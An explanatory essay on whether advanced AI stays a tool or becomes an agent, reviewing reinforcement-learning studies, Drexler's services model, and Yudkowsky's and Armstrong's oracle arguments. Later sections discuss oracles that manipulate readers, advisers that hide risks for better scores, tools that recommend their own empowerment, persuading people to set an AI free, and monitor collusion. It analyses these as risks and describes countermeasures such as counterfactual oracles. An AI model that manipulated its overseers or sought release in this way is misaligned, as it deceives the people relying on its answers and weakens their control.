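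That explanation doesn't fit the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also studied models that had skipped the imitation stage and still found narrowing. The two studies may disagree because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, whereas the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than that to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also left out early runs in which training didn't improve the model.

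The training method itself explains why some success has to come first. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward r with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training shifts the model towards the successful solution. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, less than 1 percent of its groups of eight will include a success. This difficulty didn't arise in AlphaGo's self-play, because one side won every game.

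Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested reinforcement learning on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then gave the models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of their ability, followed by more reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. These few demonstrations gave the training something to reinforce, and average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models.

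*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows the same dependence in a very simple task with two operations on a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The test problems require both, in sequences of two to four steps. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved on the first attempt, before and after identical reinforcement learning.

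| What the model had learned beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, with 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, with 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Perfect accuracy on both operations was not enough for two of the three models. Qu checked the training logs of the third, Gemma, and found that it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough to start the process. For Qwen3 with 100 combined examples, pass@64 also rose from 18 to 48 percent, so the training did more than make common successes more frequent.

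Researchers still disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills without seeing combined examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only when the model had first seen some two-part solutions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with programs that simulate moving objects. When these programs needed skills the model had never practised together, the share it got right rose from almost zero to 60 or 70 percent. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, so merging two pieces of code may be easier than combining two mathematical ideas.

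Both of those studies found that success stayed near zero when a problem required a qualitatively new kind of solution. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) claims the opposite for spatial tasks with images, where trained models solved problems that the base model could not solve however many times it tried. Gemma's training logs are a reason for caution, because a model can fail every test problem and still succeed occasionally in training.

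This evidence fits Barak's account well on familiar material but less well at the edge of a model's ability, where learning from rewards can build solutions that the predictor almost never produced. It gives little support to the idea that reward alone can replace what the predictor learned from data. The language models in these experiments had between 100 million and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and most of the training runs were short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that much longer training could first narrow a model's range of solutions and later widen it, as the model exhausts its most likely solutions and less likely ones begin to receive rewards.

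### When the model can search

Writing out a solution is a very limited form of acting. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models that could also search a small collection of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first identify the director. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts do not help, because the second query depends on the first result.

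One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate expert searches and another was trained by reinforcement learning, both on the same 200 questions. Each model then had 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt where searching was allowed. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved at least once.

| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
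|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but their comparison with the base model is weak evidence for this. On sequential questions, the trained model gained five problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, with nine problems gained and one lost. Even there, the training mostly improved how the model used the documents it found and had little effect on what it searched for.

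The base model solved 77 of the sequential questions without extra training once a scaffold let it search. It needed to see each result before choosing the next query. A person could make this possible by running each search and pasting in the result, although the delays would add up on longer jobs.

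## The case that tools and bounded services last

Someone can accept that acting makes a system more capable and still expect most advanced AI to stay a tool, or at least to do only limited jobs. Karnofsky expected this in 2012. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a much fuller case for it in 2019, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added an argument about business incentives in 2025.

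The writers who make this case don't all expect the same thing to last. Karnofsky's tool leaves every action to a person. Drexler accepts agents as long as each has a bounded job. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep AI under control, but doubt that this will usually mean a person approving every step.

### Karnofsky's default picture

Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* that existing software already worked as a tool and kept overtaking people in surprising new areas. If programs became generally intelligent by continuing on that path, they would still be tools.

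Karnofsky's opponents hoped to make a superhuman agent safe by designing the right goal for it. He asked what kind of program would let its designers write its goal but not let them replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. A computer copy of a human brain might have no tool mode, but nobody would know how to write a goal into it either.

Others told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process was bound to produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He suggested that a tool could take part in self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds, and that the result would be a better tool.

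Developers did not write out how today's language models score options, as he pictured they would, so the models' reasoning is much less transparent than he hoped. But computing and executing are still separate, because the model only produces the text of a command and a scaffold runs it. Anyone who controls the scaffold can remove it and just read the text, but can put it back just as easily. The separation therefore shows that a tool mode will be available, but not that people will choose it.

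The software of 2012 is also weak evidence about what people prefer, because few programs were good enough to trust with an open-ended job. When a program was good enough, people often let it act. Readers of the reposted objection mentioned autopilots, trading algorithms and guided missiles.

### How Drexler's services fit together

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translation, which ends when the service returns the translated text. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its developers would still select it for translating well and efficiently. Using computation for anything else would therefore make it less likely to be selected.

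Developing a new service is also a task, which includes interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, testing the product and monitoring it in use. People do much of this work now, and Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually speed up all human tasks, it can speed up AI research too. AI would then help build better AI through the research process, without any system having to rewrite itself. A translation service, for example, would stay as it is until a development service had built and tested a replacement.

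Together, the services supply the generality that people usually expect from a single AGI. If no service can do a job, the development services make one that can. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that agents in this picture "are not central, they are products".

Drexler also answers the claim that competition will remove people because they slow things down. He distinguishes participating in a process from guiding or monitoring it. Participation may slow the work, though it can also improve it. Guidance and monitoring need not delay it, since people can set a research programme's objectives or watch where its resources go while the work continues. He limits this argument to basic research on AI methods. Products that affect the outside world need more human involvement, but he thinks much of it is useful because design includes finding out what people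 want.

Drexler concedes that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as missile guidance and financial trading. But strategic decisions allow more time, the stakes are higher, and people often disagree about what a good result would be. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one quickly. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

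This arrangement depends on honest advice. Suppose a plan would earn a company $100 million if the directors followed it and nothing if they didn't. An honest account persuades them half the time, and an account that hides the risks persuades them 90 percent of the time. If developers score the adviser on what the company earns, hiding the risks raises its expected score from 50 to 90. Drexler would score it on the result given that the directors accept the plan:

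score = E(result | advice accepted)

The score is then 100 in either case, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading them. Scoring this way is harder with real data, because developers see results only from clients who took the advice. An adviser could raise the average result by discouraging the clients with the poorest prospects. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice.

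### Designing a drug

An early draft of a paper by Nate Soares gives the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many different tasks, and that developers are unlikely to treat it as a single job for one system. The hypothetical search for a kidney drug below follows Drexler's outline, with invented figures.

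| Stage | Limit | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a disease and a target protein | $40 million | The company's directors |
| Turn the request into a technical specification | One document | Chemists, who answer questions and approve it |
| Generate and score possible molecules | 50,000 hours of computing | No one until the hours run out |
| Look for faults in the best 200 | Those 200 molecules | Chemists, who choose 20 to make |
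| Make and test the 20 in a robotic laboratory | A fixed list of experiments | Scientists, who can stop the work at any time |
| Test the best one in people | An approved trial plan | Regulators, doctors and patients |

Only the directors aim to treat kidney disease. The program that generates molecules has the much smaller objective of finding some that score well for predicted binding, safety and ease of manufacture. A bigger budget or a more lenient regulator would not improve any molecule's score.

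If the program searches through millions of molecules, it will still tend to find some that score highly only because the scoring model is wrong about them. The laboratory tests should catch these, though some chemistry will be wasted on them. The robotic laboratory is an agent, since nobody approves each experiment, but its task ends with the list.

Keeping people in charge adds little time at first. If a drug project takes ten years, or 520 weeks, and people spend 20 of those weeks making decisions, automating the decisions saves less than 4 percent of the time. But if AI cuts the other 500 weeks to 50, the decisions take up 20 weeks out of 70, or 29 percent, and the company has a much stronger reason to rush or automate them. Human trials limit how much AI can shorten the other work, since nobody can observe five years of side effects in five weeks.

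### Whether one integrated system would win

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He agrees that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he thinks the model faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

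Ngo doubts that complex work can always be divided up. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that understanding. He accepts that an AGI might have separate parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because systems that learn their own internal structure already do better. He also points out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count as one.

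He also expected that services needing similar abilities would merge, because one system that learns new tasks quickly is cheaper than many that each need separate training.

Branwen reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that learned designs beat handmade ones. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Drexler's report among its links, with a note that Drexler expects "narrow-domain tool AI" to win economically. Drexler's claim is somewhat different, since his services can be agents and have very broad knowledge. He also accepts end-to-end learning, provided the task is bounded.

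Language models are evidence for Ngo's argument about merging services. A single model can now translate a contract, write a program and summarise a medical paper, so companies no longer need to train a separate network for each task. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

Drexler's position is defensible if the limits on a service come from its task and permissions. One customer can use a model for translation while another uses a copy of it for programming, and the copies need not share a goal, memory or access to files. But Drexler also relies on AI systems to criticise and monitor one another, and he thinks they could collude only under unusual and fragile conditions. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a copy that checks another's work may miss the same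 mistake even without collusion.

Some work is probably easier to divide than other work. Drug research already passes between specialists, with written results at each stage. Writing an essay has no such natural breaks, but the job is short and a person can read the result before using it. The services model is weakest for long jobs that are hard to divide and that nobody can check along the way, such as running a company.

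### When a chain of services is an agent

Ngo expects companies to remove people from the process to become more efficient. He sees no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. The separate systems could then merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

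Drexler's main defence is that a system made of many agents need not behave like one agent, since its members can compete with and criticise each other. This is true of a market or a parliament, but it depends on how the parts connect. Suppose the company in the drug example replaces its chemists with a program that chooses the molecules, orders the tests and repeats the process until a molecule succeeds. The other components are unchanged, but nobody now approves each step, so the chain has become an agent.

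The danger depends largely on the new program's goal. If the goal is a good result in the laboratory, little outside the laboratory would help the program achieve it. But if the company trains the whole chain to maximise sales, each part will change in whatever way raises sales, which could include misleading doctors about side effects.

Ngo calls such a program an overseer. He thinks an overseer that could handle any task would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to complete complicated plans, so it would be much harder to keep within bounds than a translator. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, so the question is again whether divided systems can compete.

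In a passage that a commenter quotes in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". Services that can build anything can build an agent with open-ended goals. He hopes that people will already have superhuman advice and security services by then, and that these will help to contain such an agent. So the model mainly predicts which systems will come first and what people will need, and it doesn't guarantee that everyone will stop at services.

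### The business case for control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They predict that this control will come mostly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

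They largely agree with Branwen about the human in the loop. If a person has to approve every action, they write, the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer the methods engineers already use with other machines and software. A company can give a system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

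Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax approach to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause the difference in commercial success.

Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence. The example is therefore better evidence for markets and regulators together than for markets alone. Waymo's cars are also agents, so its success suggests that a company can profit from keeping an agent under control. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view but not Karnofsky's forecast.

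The argument is strongest when a company suffers the consequences of its own failures. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that industries from steamboats to meatpacking cut corners on safety when the harm fell on others, and they say social media has turned out differently from self-driving cars. They leave out military AI. They also admit that a very large company could do enormous harm before its carelessness put it out of business. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse.

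Unreliability is one of the main things holding businesses back from using agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan and others, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. That lag is a good reason to expect businesses to supervise agents today, but it becomes a weaker reason as agents improve. A fall in the error rate can reverse the choice between a tool and an agent, as it did in the 40-step job.

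*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, or just another tool. The journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but is much more worried about its risks.

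A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems that act as oracles. The post argues that a technology with that much general ability probably isn't normal in any useful sense. If the description is accurate, executives keep formal authority, as Drexler expected, but the AI in effect runs the company.

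### Systems that only predict

Some very capable systems still only make predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Its public database contains more than 200 million predictions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model alongside its traditional physics-based one since February 2025. The model predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and repeats this many times to forecast days ahead, without taking any action that affects the weather.

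Systems such as AlphaFold and weather models make predictions that are useful on their own, and many people want the same prediction for different purposes. A farmer, an airline and a flood agency can all use one storm forecast, but no single action would serve all three. The developers also had large records of past measurements, so the models could learn without running their own experiments. And the predictions don't affect the outcome, since a protein folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts.

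Predictors are less dependable when their data reflects human decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

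There is little reason to turn AlphaFold or a weather model into an agent for the sake of speed. A biologist may spend months on experiments after receiving a structure in minutes, and an agency that orders an evacuation is accountable for that decision. These systems show that a predictor can be extremely useful for years without becoming an agent. But both are narrow, so they provide little evidence about what people will do with a system that can also write emails and use a computer.

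Such tools can also become parts of an agent without changing. A program that designs proteins could call AlphaFold thousands of times, choose the best candidates and order them from a laboratory. In Barak's forklift analogy, the driver would then be a machine.

### What would count against this view

Karnofsky's forecast was about the form advanced AI would normally take, so it fails if the developers of the most general systems sell them mainly as agents. Those developers have moved a long way in that direction since 2022. The forecast would fail more completely if they stopped offering a version that only answers questions.

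Drexler's account needs a different test, because a successful trading agent or self-driving car is consistent with it. Researchers could give the same long project to two systems built from the same model. One would be a single agent with a broad goal and access to everything it might need, and the other a set of services with fixed permissions, with people making the decisions between stages. If the single agent regularly produced better results for the same money, even after counting the damage from its failures, Drexler would be wrong that such agents offer no compelling advantage. He would also be wrong that people would keep authority if boards began to let AI systems set company strategy without a person choosing among the options.

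It would damage Narayanan and Kapoor's case if companies loosened their controls, had serious accidents and still took customers from careful rivals. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* predicts that the evidence will falsify both claims. Narayanan and Kapoor discount persuasion experiments in which people only give a small sum to charity, since people often do that anyway. But an AI that could reliably persuade its supervisors to do something harmful would undermine their case, because most of the controls they recommend depend on a person being willing to use them.

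## The case that an oracle is dangerous even if nobody makes it an agent

Even if every advanced AI stayed a tool, people would still act on its answers, so a system could pursue a goal by influencing its readers, without running a command or sending an email. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that this problem would be hard to avoid in Karnofsky's tool AI, and later writers formalized part of his concern mathematically. They have also proposed fixes, all of which limit what the oracle can usefully tell people.

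### The four missing parts of a Google Maps AGI

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky examined the few lines of code Karnofsky had used to sketch his "Google Maps AGI". He called four components "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. The program needs a way to determine what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts where each action would lead, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the chosen plan to the user.

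Karnofsky's code seemed not to need a clever planner, because it looped through every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. Route-finding programs take shortcuts in their search, and some accept a slightly worse route to answer faster, so the result depends on the search method as well as the user's request.

Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out exactly where any sequence of moves leads, but researchers took 15 years to prove that one position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He concluded that an oracle able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is far more than finding a route on a road map requires.

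Language models usually understand ordinary requests, so the program's ability to grasp what the user wants seems less mysterious than it did in 2012. The explanation is still the hard part for safety.

### Why reporting a plan can be an action

If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that names a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer. People could not confirm even that the protein would fold as predicted. AlphaFold can now help check the folding, but it can't help check whether the protein cures cancer.

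Yudkowsky expected that users, after taking enough answers on trust, would ask for plans they could understand, and that developers would then have the program score plans partly on how well users understood them. More formally, he wrote, the program's task would become to "increase the correspondence between the user’s belief about relevant consequences and reality". The program would then compare possible explanations by predicting how each would affect the user's mind, which means it would be choosing an action by its consequences.

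Karnofsky's tool picks the plan with the highest score and displays it in a fixed format. If m is a message and U the score of an outcome, the system that Yudkowsky feared instead calculates

m* = argmax U(outcome after a person reads m)

The reader's reaction is now one of the means by which the system gets a high score.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this prediction is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

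The example isn't quite coherent, because the oracle also tells the patient that the disease will not go away, which is false if death counts as getting rid of it. But it shows how an answer can meet two reasonable-sounding requirements, accuracy and low cost, and still be terrible.

Changing the requirement creates a different problem. If developers score the oracle on how good the outcome is, a false statement may score well because it leads the reader to do the right thing. Yudkowsky expected an oracle scored on how happy the reader becomes to steer people towards drugs. He objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that somebody still has to write a program that does it safely. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

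### Keeping the plan apart from its presentation

Karnofsky answered in the comments that the program could choose the plan in one step and present it in another. He supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy and print it with a fixed algorithm "not driven by a utility function". A second fixed algorithm would answer questions about the policy's effects, and the program would contain no code to carry out the policy. People would adjust the program and run it again until the policy looked safe, then implement it by other means.

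This answers the disease example well. The program would score treatments by their effects on the disease and the budget, and the printing algorithm would display the one with the highest score. The program would never search through possible wordings, so it would never find that causing despair costs little.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own inputs, using programs that could represent the world in any way, so the algorithm would have no plan in human terms to print. He also thought that describing a plan's effects requires knowing which effects matter. For example, two plans might both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one of them destroys her music collection. A program without the information that people value music has no basis for mentioning the loss. It can't list every consequence, because the list would never end.

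Karnofsky thought that ordinary software had dealt with such problems many times. Google Maps, for example, shows a driver where the route goes and why it makes sense, even though it does not reason as a driver does. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could find out why it made a given recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of seeing why, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

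Yudkowsky's objection shows that the printing step needs to contain a lot of information about human values, but not that the program must choose its words for their effect. A fixed report could give the predicted change in deaths, injuries, costs and lost property for every plan. It would leave out the music collection, but such an omission is much less dangerous than a search for persuasive wording.

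Omissions from the program's report still matter when the planner is powerful. In Karnofsky's description, users keep adjusting the program until a policy looks safe. They reject every policy with a reported harm and stop at the first one without any, even though it may have harms the report omits. The more policies the program can generate, the more chances it has to find a harmful one that looks safe.

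Today's chatbots lack the separation Karnofsky proposed, because the same network works out an answer and puts it into words. Training on human ratings strengthens whatever wording the raters approve of, which is a mild form of the pressure Yudkowsky described. A developer who wanted a fixed reporting step would have to build one.

### When the best plan is to let the AI act

A tool that reports its plans honestly could still recommend that people turn it into an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) supposes that someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible, including the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else its owner has. Armstrong argues that the best plan for almost any goal is therefore "turn me into an agent AI with that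 goal".

The word "want" in his title is misleading, because the argument only requires the tool to compare scores. Suppose a hospital asks how to shorten its waiting times for $1 million. A new scanner would cut them by 10 percent, hiring more staff would cut them by 15 percent, and letting the AI book every appointment would cut them by 30 percent. A tool that ranks plans by waiting time will put the AI option first, just as a route finder puts the fastest road first.

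The result depends on what the hospital asked. If it had asked how long patients will wait in March, the tool would have had no plan to recommend. If it had asked the tool to choose between the scanner and the staff, the AI would not have been one of the options. The argument applies when the tool can predict what it would achieve as an agent, and the question asks for a plan, leaves the means open and doesn't count giving up control as a drawback. Many of the most valuable questions are like this, because people often consult an adviser when they don't know what their options are.

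A reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, which will stop after making the suggestion, while the plan can still describe something that runs forever. Telling the tool to stop computing does not limit it to plans with a small effect on the future.

Another commenter expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, and complained that Armstrong's scenario was too vague to be very informative. Armstrong had introduced the argument as "somewhat weaker" than a similar one about systems that aim only for a good enough result. The argument works for a simple model, such as the hospital's three options, but this is weak evidence of how often real tools would give this advice.

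The advice is not necessarily harmful either. The hospital's managers can read it, think about what might go wrong and hire the staff instead. Armstrong was more concerned about plans in which the AI's new role is hard to see. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult it often and always follow its advice. He added that a tool might have a reason to mislead people about this, depending on the preferences its developers had given it. It would have such a reason only if its score depended on what its readers end up doing, so this is a case of the problem with explanations that Yudkowsky raised.

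### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle that never recommends anything can also affect the world. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines performative prediction as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. One of its examples is credit scoring, where customers change their finances to suit the model until it no longer works. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If customers hear a prediction that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

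Suppose an oracle says that an event has probability p, and people then react. The answer is accurate after they have heard it only if

P(event | answer = p) = p

At least one such answer exists whenever the true probability changes smoothly with the announced one. The true probability can't be below 0 when the oracle announces 0, and it can't be above 1 when the oracle announces 1, so the two must be equal for some announcement from 0 to 1. Economists proved versions of this in 1954, in reply to claims that nobody could accurately predict social events in public.

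The difficulty is that a question may have several self-confirming answers. Jobst Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everybody works. The chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle says 0.1, and 0.9 if it says 0.9. An answer of 0.8 also confirms itself, but it is unstable, because an announcement slightly below 0.8 makes the true chance fall even further below 0.8. If the oracle then keeps correcting its forecast, it will end up at 0.1.

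All three answers are honest, but they lead to very different futures for the company. An oracle that picks one is making a choice about the world, and the founder's question gives it no basis for that choice.

Accuracy doesn't settle which self-confirming answer an oracle gives either. A common measure is expected squared error, which for a self-confirming answer p is p(1 − p). It equals 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. An oracle that minimizes expected error would therefore avoid 0.8, but it could give either 0.1, which makes failure likely, or 0.9, which makes success likely.

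### When honesty gets the worst score

An oracle that picks its answer to minimise its error may not even give an answer that confirms itself. Suppose a town asks whether an appeal to save its theatre will raise enough money. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 0.3. If it publishes a probability p, donors react and the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only answer that matches the resulting chance is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

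Writing q for the true chance after publication, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

This error is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1, where it is 0.2. An oracle that minimises it will announce either that the appeal is certain to fail, when it has a 20 percent chance of success, or that it is certain to succeed, when the chance is 80 percent. Either statement is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it has a lower error than the honest answer because an extreme forecast pushes the appeal towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

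In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that makes stating your true belief the best strategy as long as the forecast can't affect the event. For each rule, they found ways the event could react to the forecast so that exactly one answer confirms itself but another scores better. Under fairly broad assumptions, the best-scoring answer almost never confirms itself unless it is at an extreme. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

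For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can bring the best-scoring answer as close as desired to a self-confirming one, provided that the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. This is provably impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that deters it when the user can audit the forecaster.

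*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that the pressure towards a predictable world can do harm even if the oracle never finds a self-confirming answer. If someone asks what would happen under each of several options, the same pressure gives a forecaster that maximises accuracy a reason to steer them towards the option with the most predictable result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes to remove that reason by making several forecasters compete, so that one can gain only what another loses. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering towards a more predictable option, because that option helps its rivals just as much. This worked in a toy environment, where it even removed manipulation that the forecasters had already learned.

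All these results depend on how the system arrives at its answer. The oracle in the theatre example predicts how donors would react to each possible announcement and chooses accordingly. A model that only fits past records doesn't make this comparison. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ordinary procedures, including repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes of its previous forecasts, end at or near self-confirming answers. That makes the forecasts accurate, but if there are several such answers, which one the process reaches may depend on where it began.

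Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* considers whether a pure predictor would push people into strange behaviour that nobody had foreseen. This could happen only if strange predictions confirm themselves better than mundane ones and the AI explores widely enough to find them. Armstrong thinks it is very hard to tell whether the first condition holds. A weather model clearly fails it, since a forecast of rain does not cause rain, but a trusted forecaster of share prices might meet both conditions.

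### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle that gains nothing by influencing its readers. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible message would persuade people to set it free and give it the highest possible reward.

Before anyone reads an answer, a random process decides whether to hide it. Usually it does not. The oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everybody, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the event and scores the hidden answer against what happened. If E is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

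R = E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so a manipulative message is worth nothing to it. The best it can do is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. Since it doesn't know in advance whether an erasure will occur, it gives the same answer when people do read it.

For the theatre, the counterfactual oracle would predict 0.3. Once the town reads this, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The oracle would have had to predict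 10.5 to be right after publication. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

This error can be an advantage when the prediction is a warning. Suppose an oracle predicts how many people an epidemic would kill if nobody read the forecast. The health service can use that number to decide how much effort to put into preventing those deaths, which would make the forecast wrong. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions of this kind.

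The design is harder to use for other questions. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that system. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the answer. Scored answers are also rare. If the process hides one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 results, and the user gets no answer to those 500 questions.

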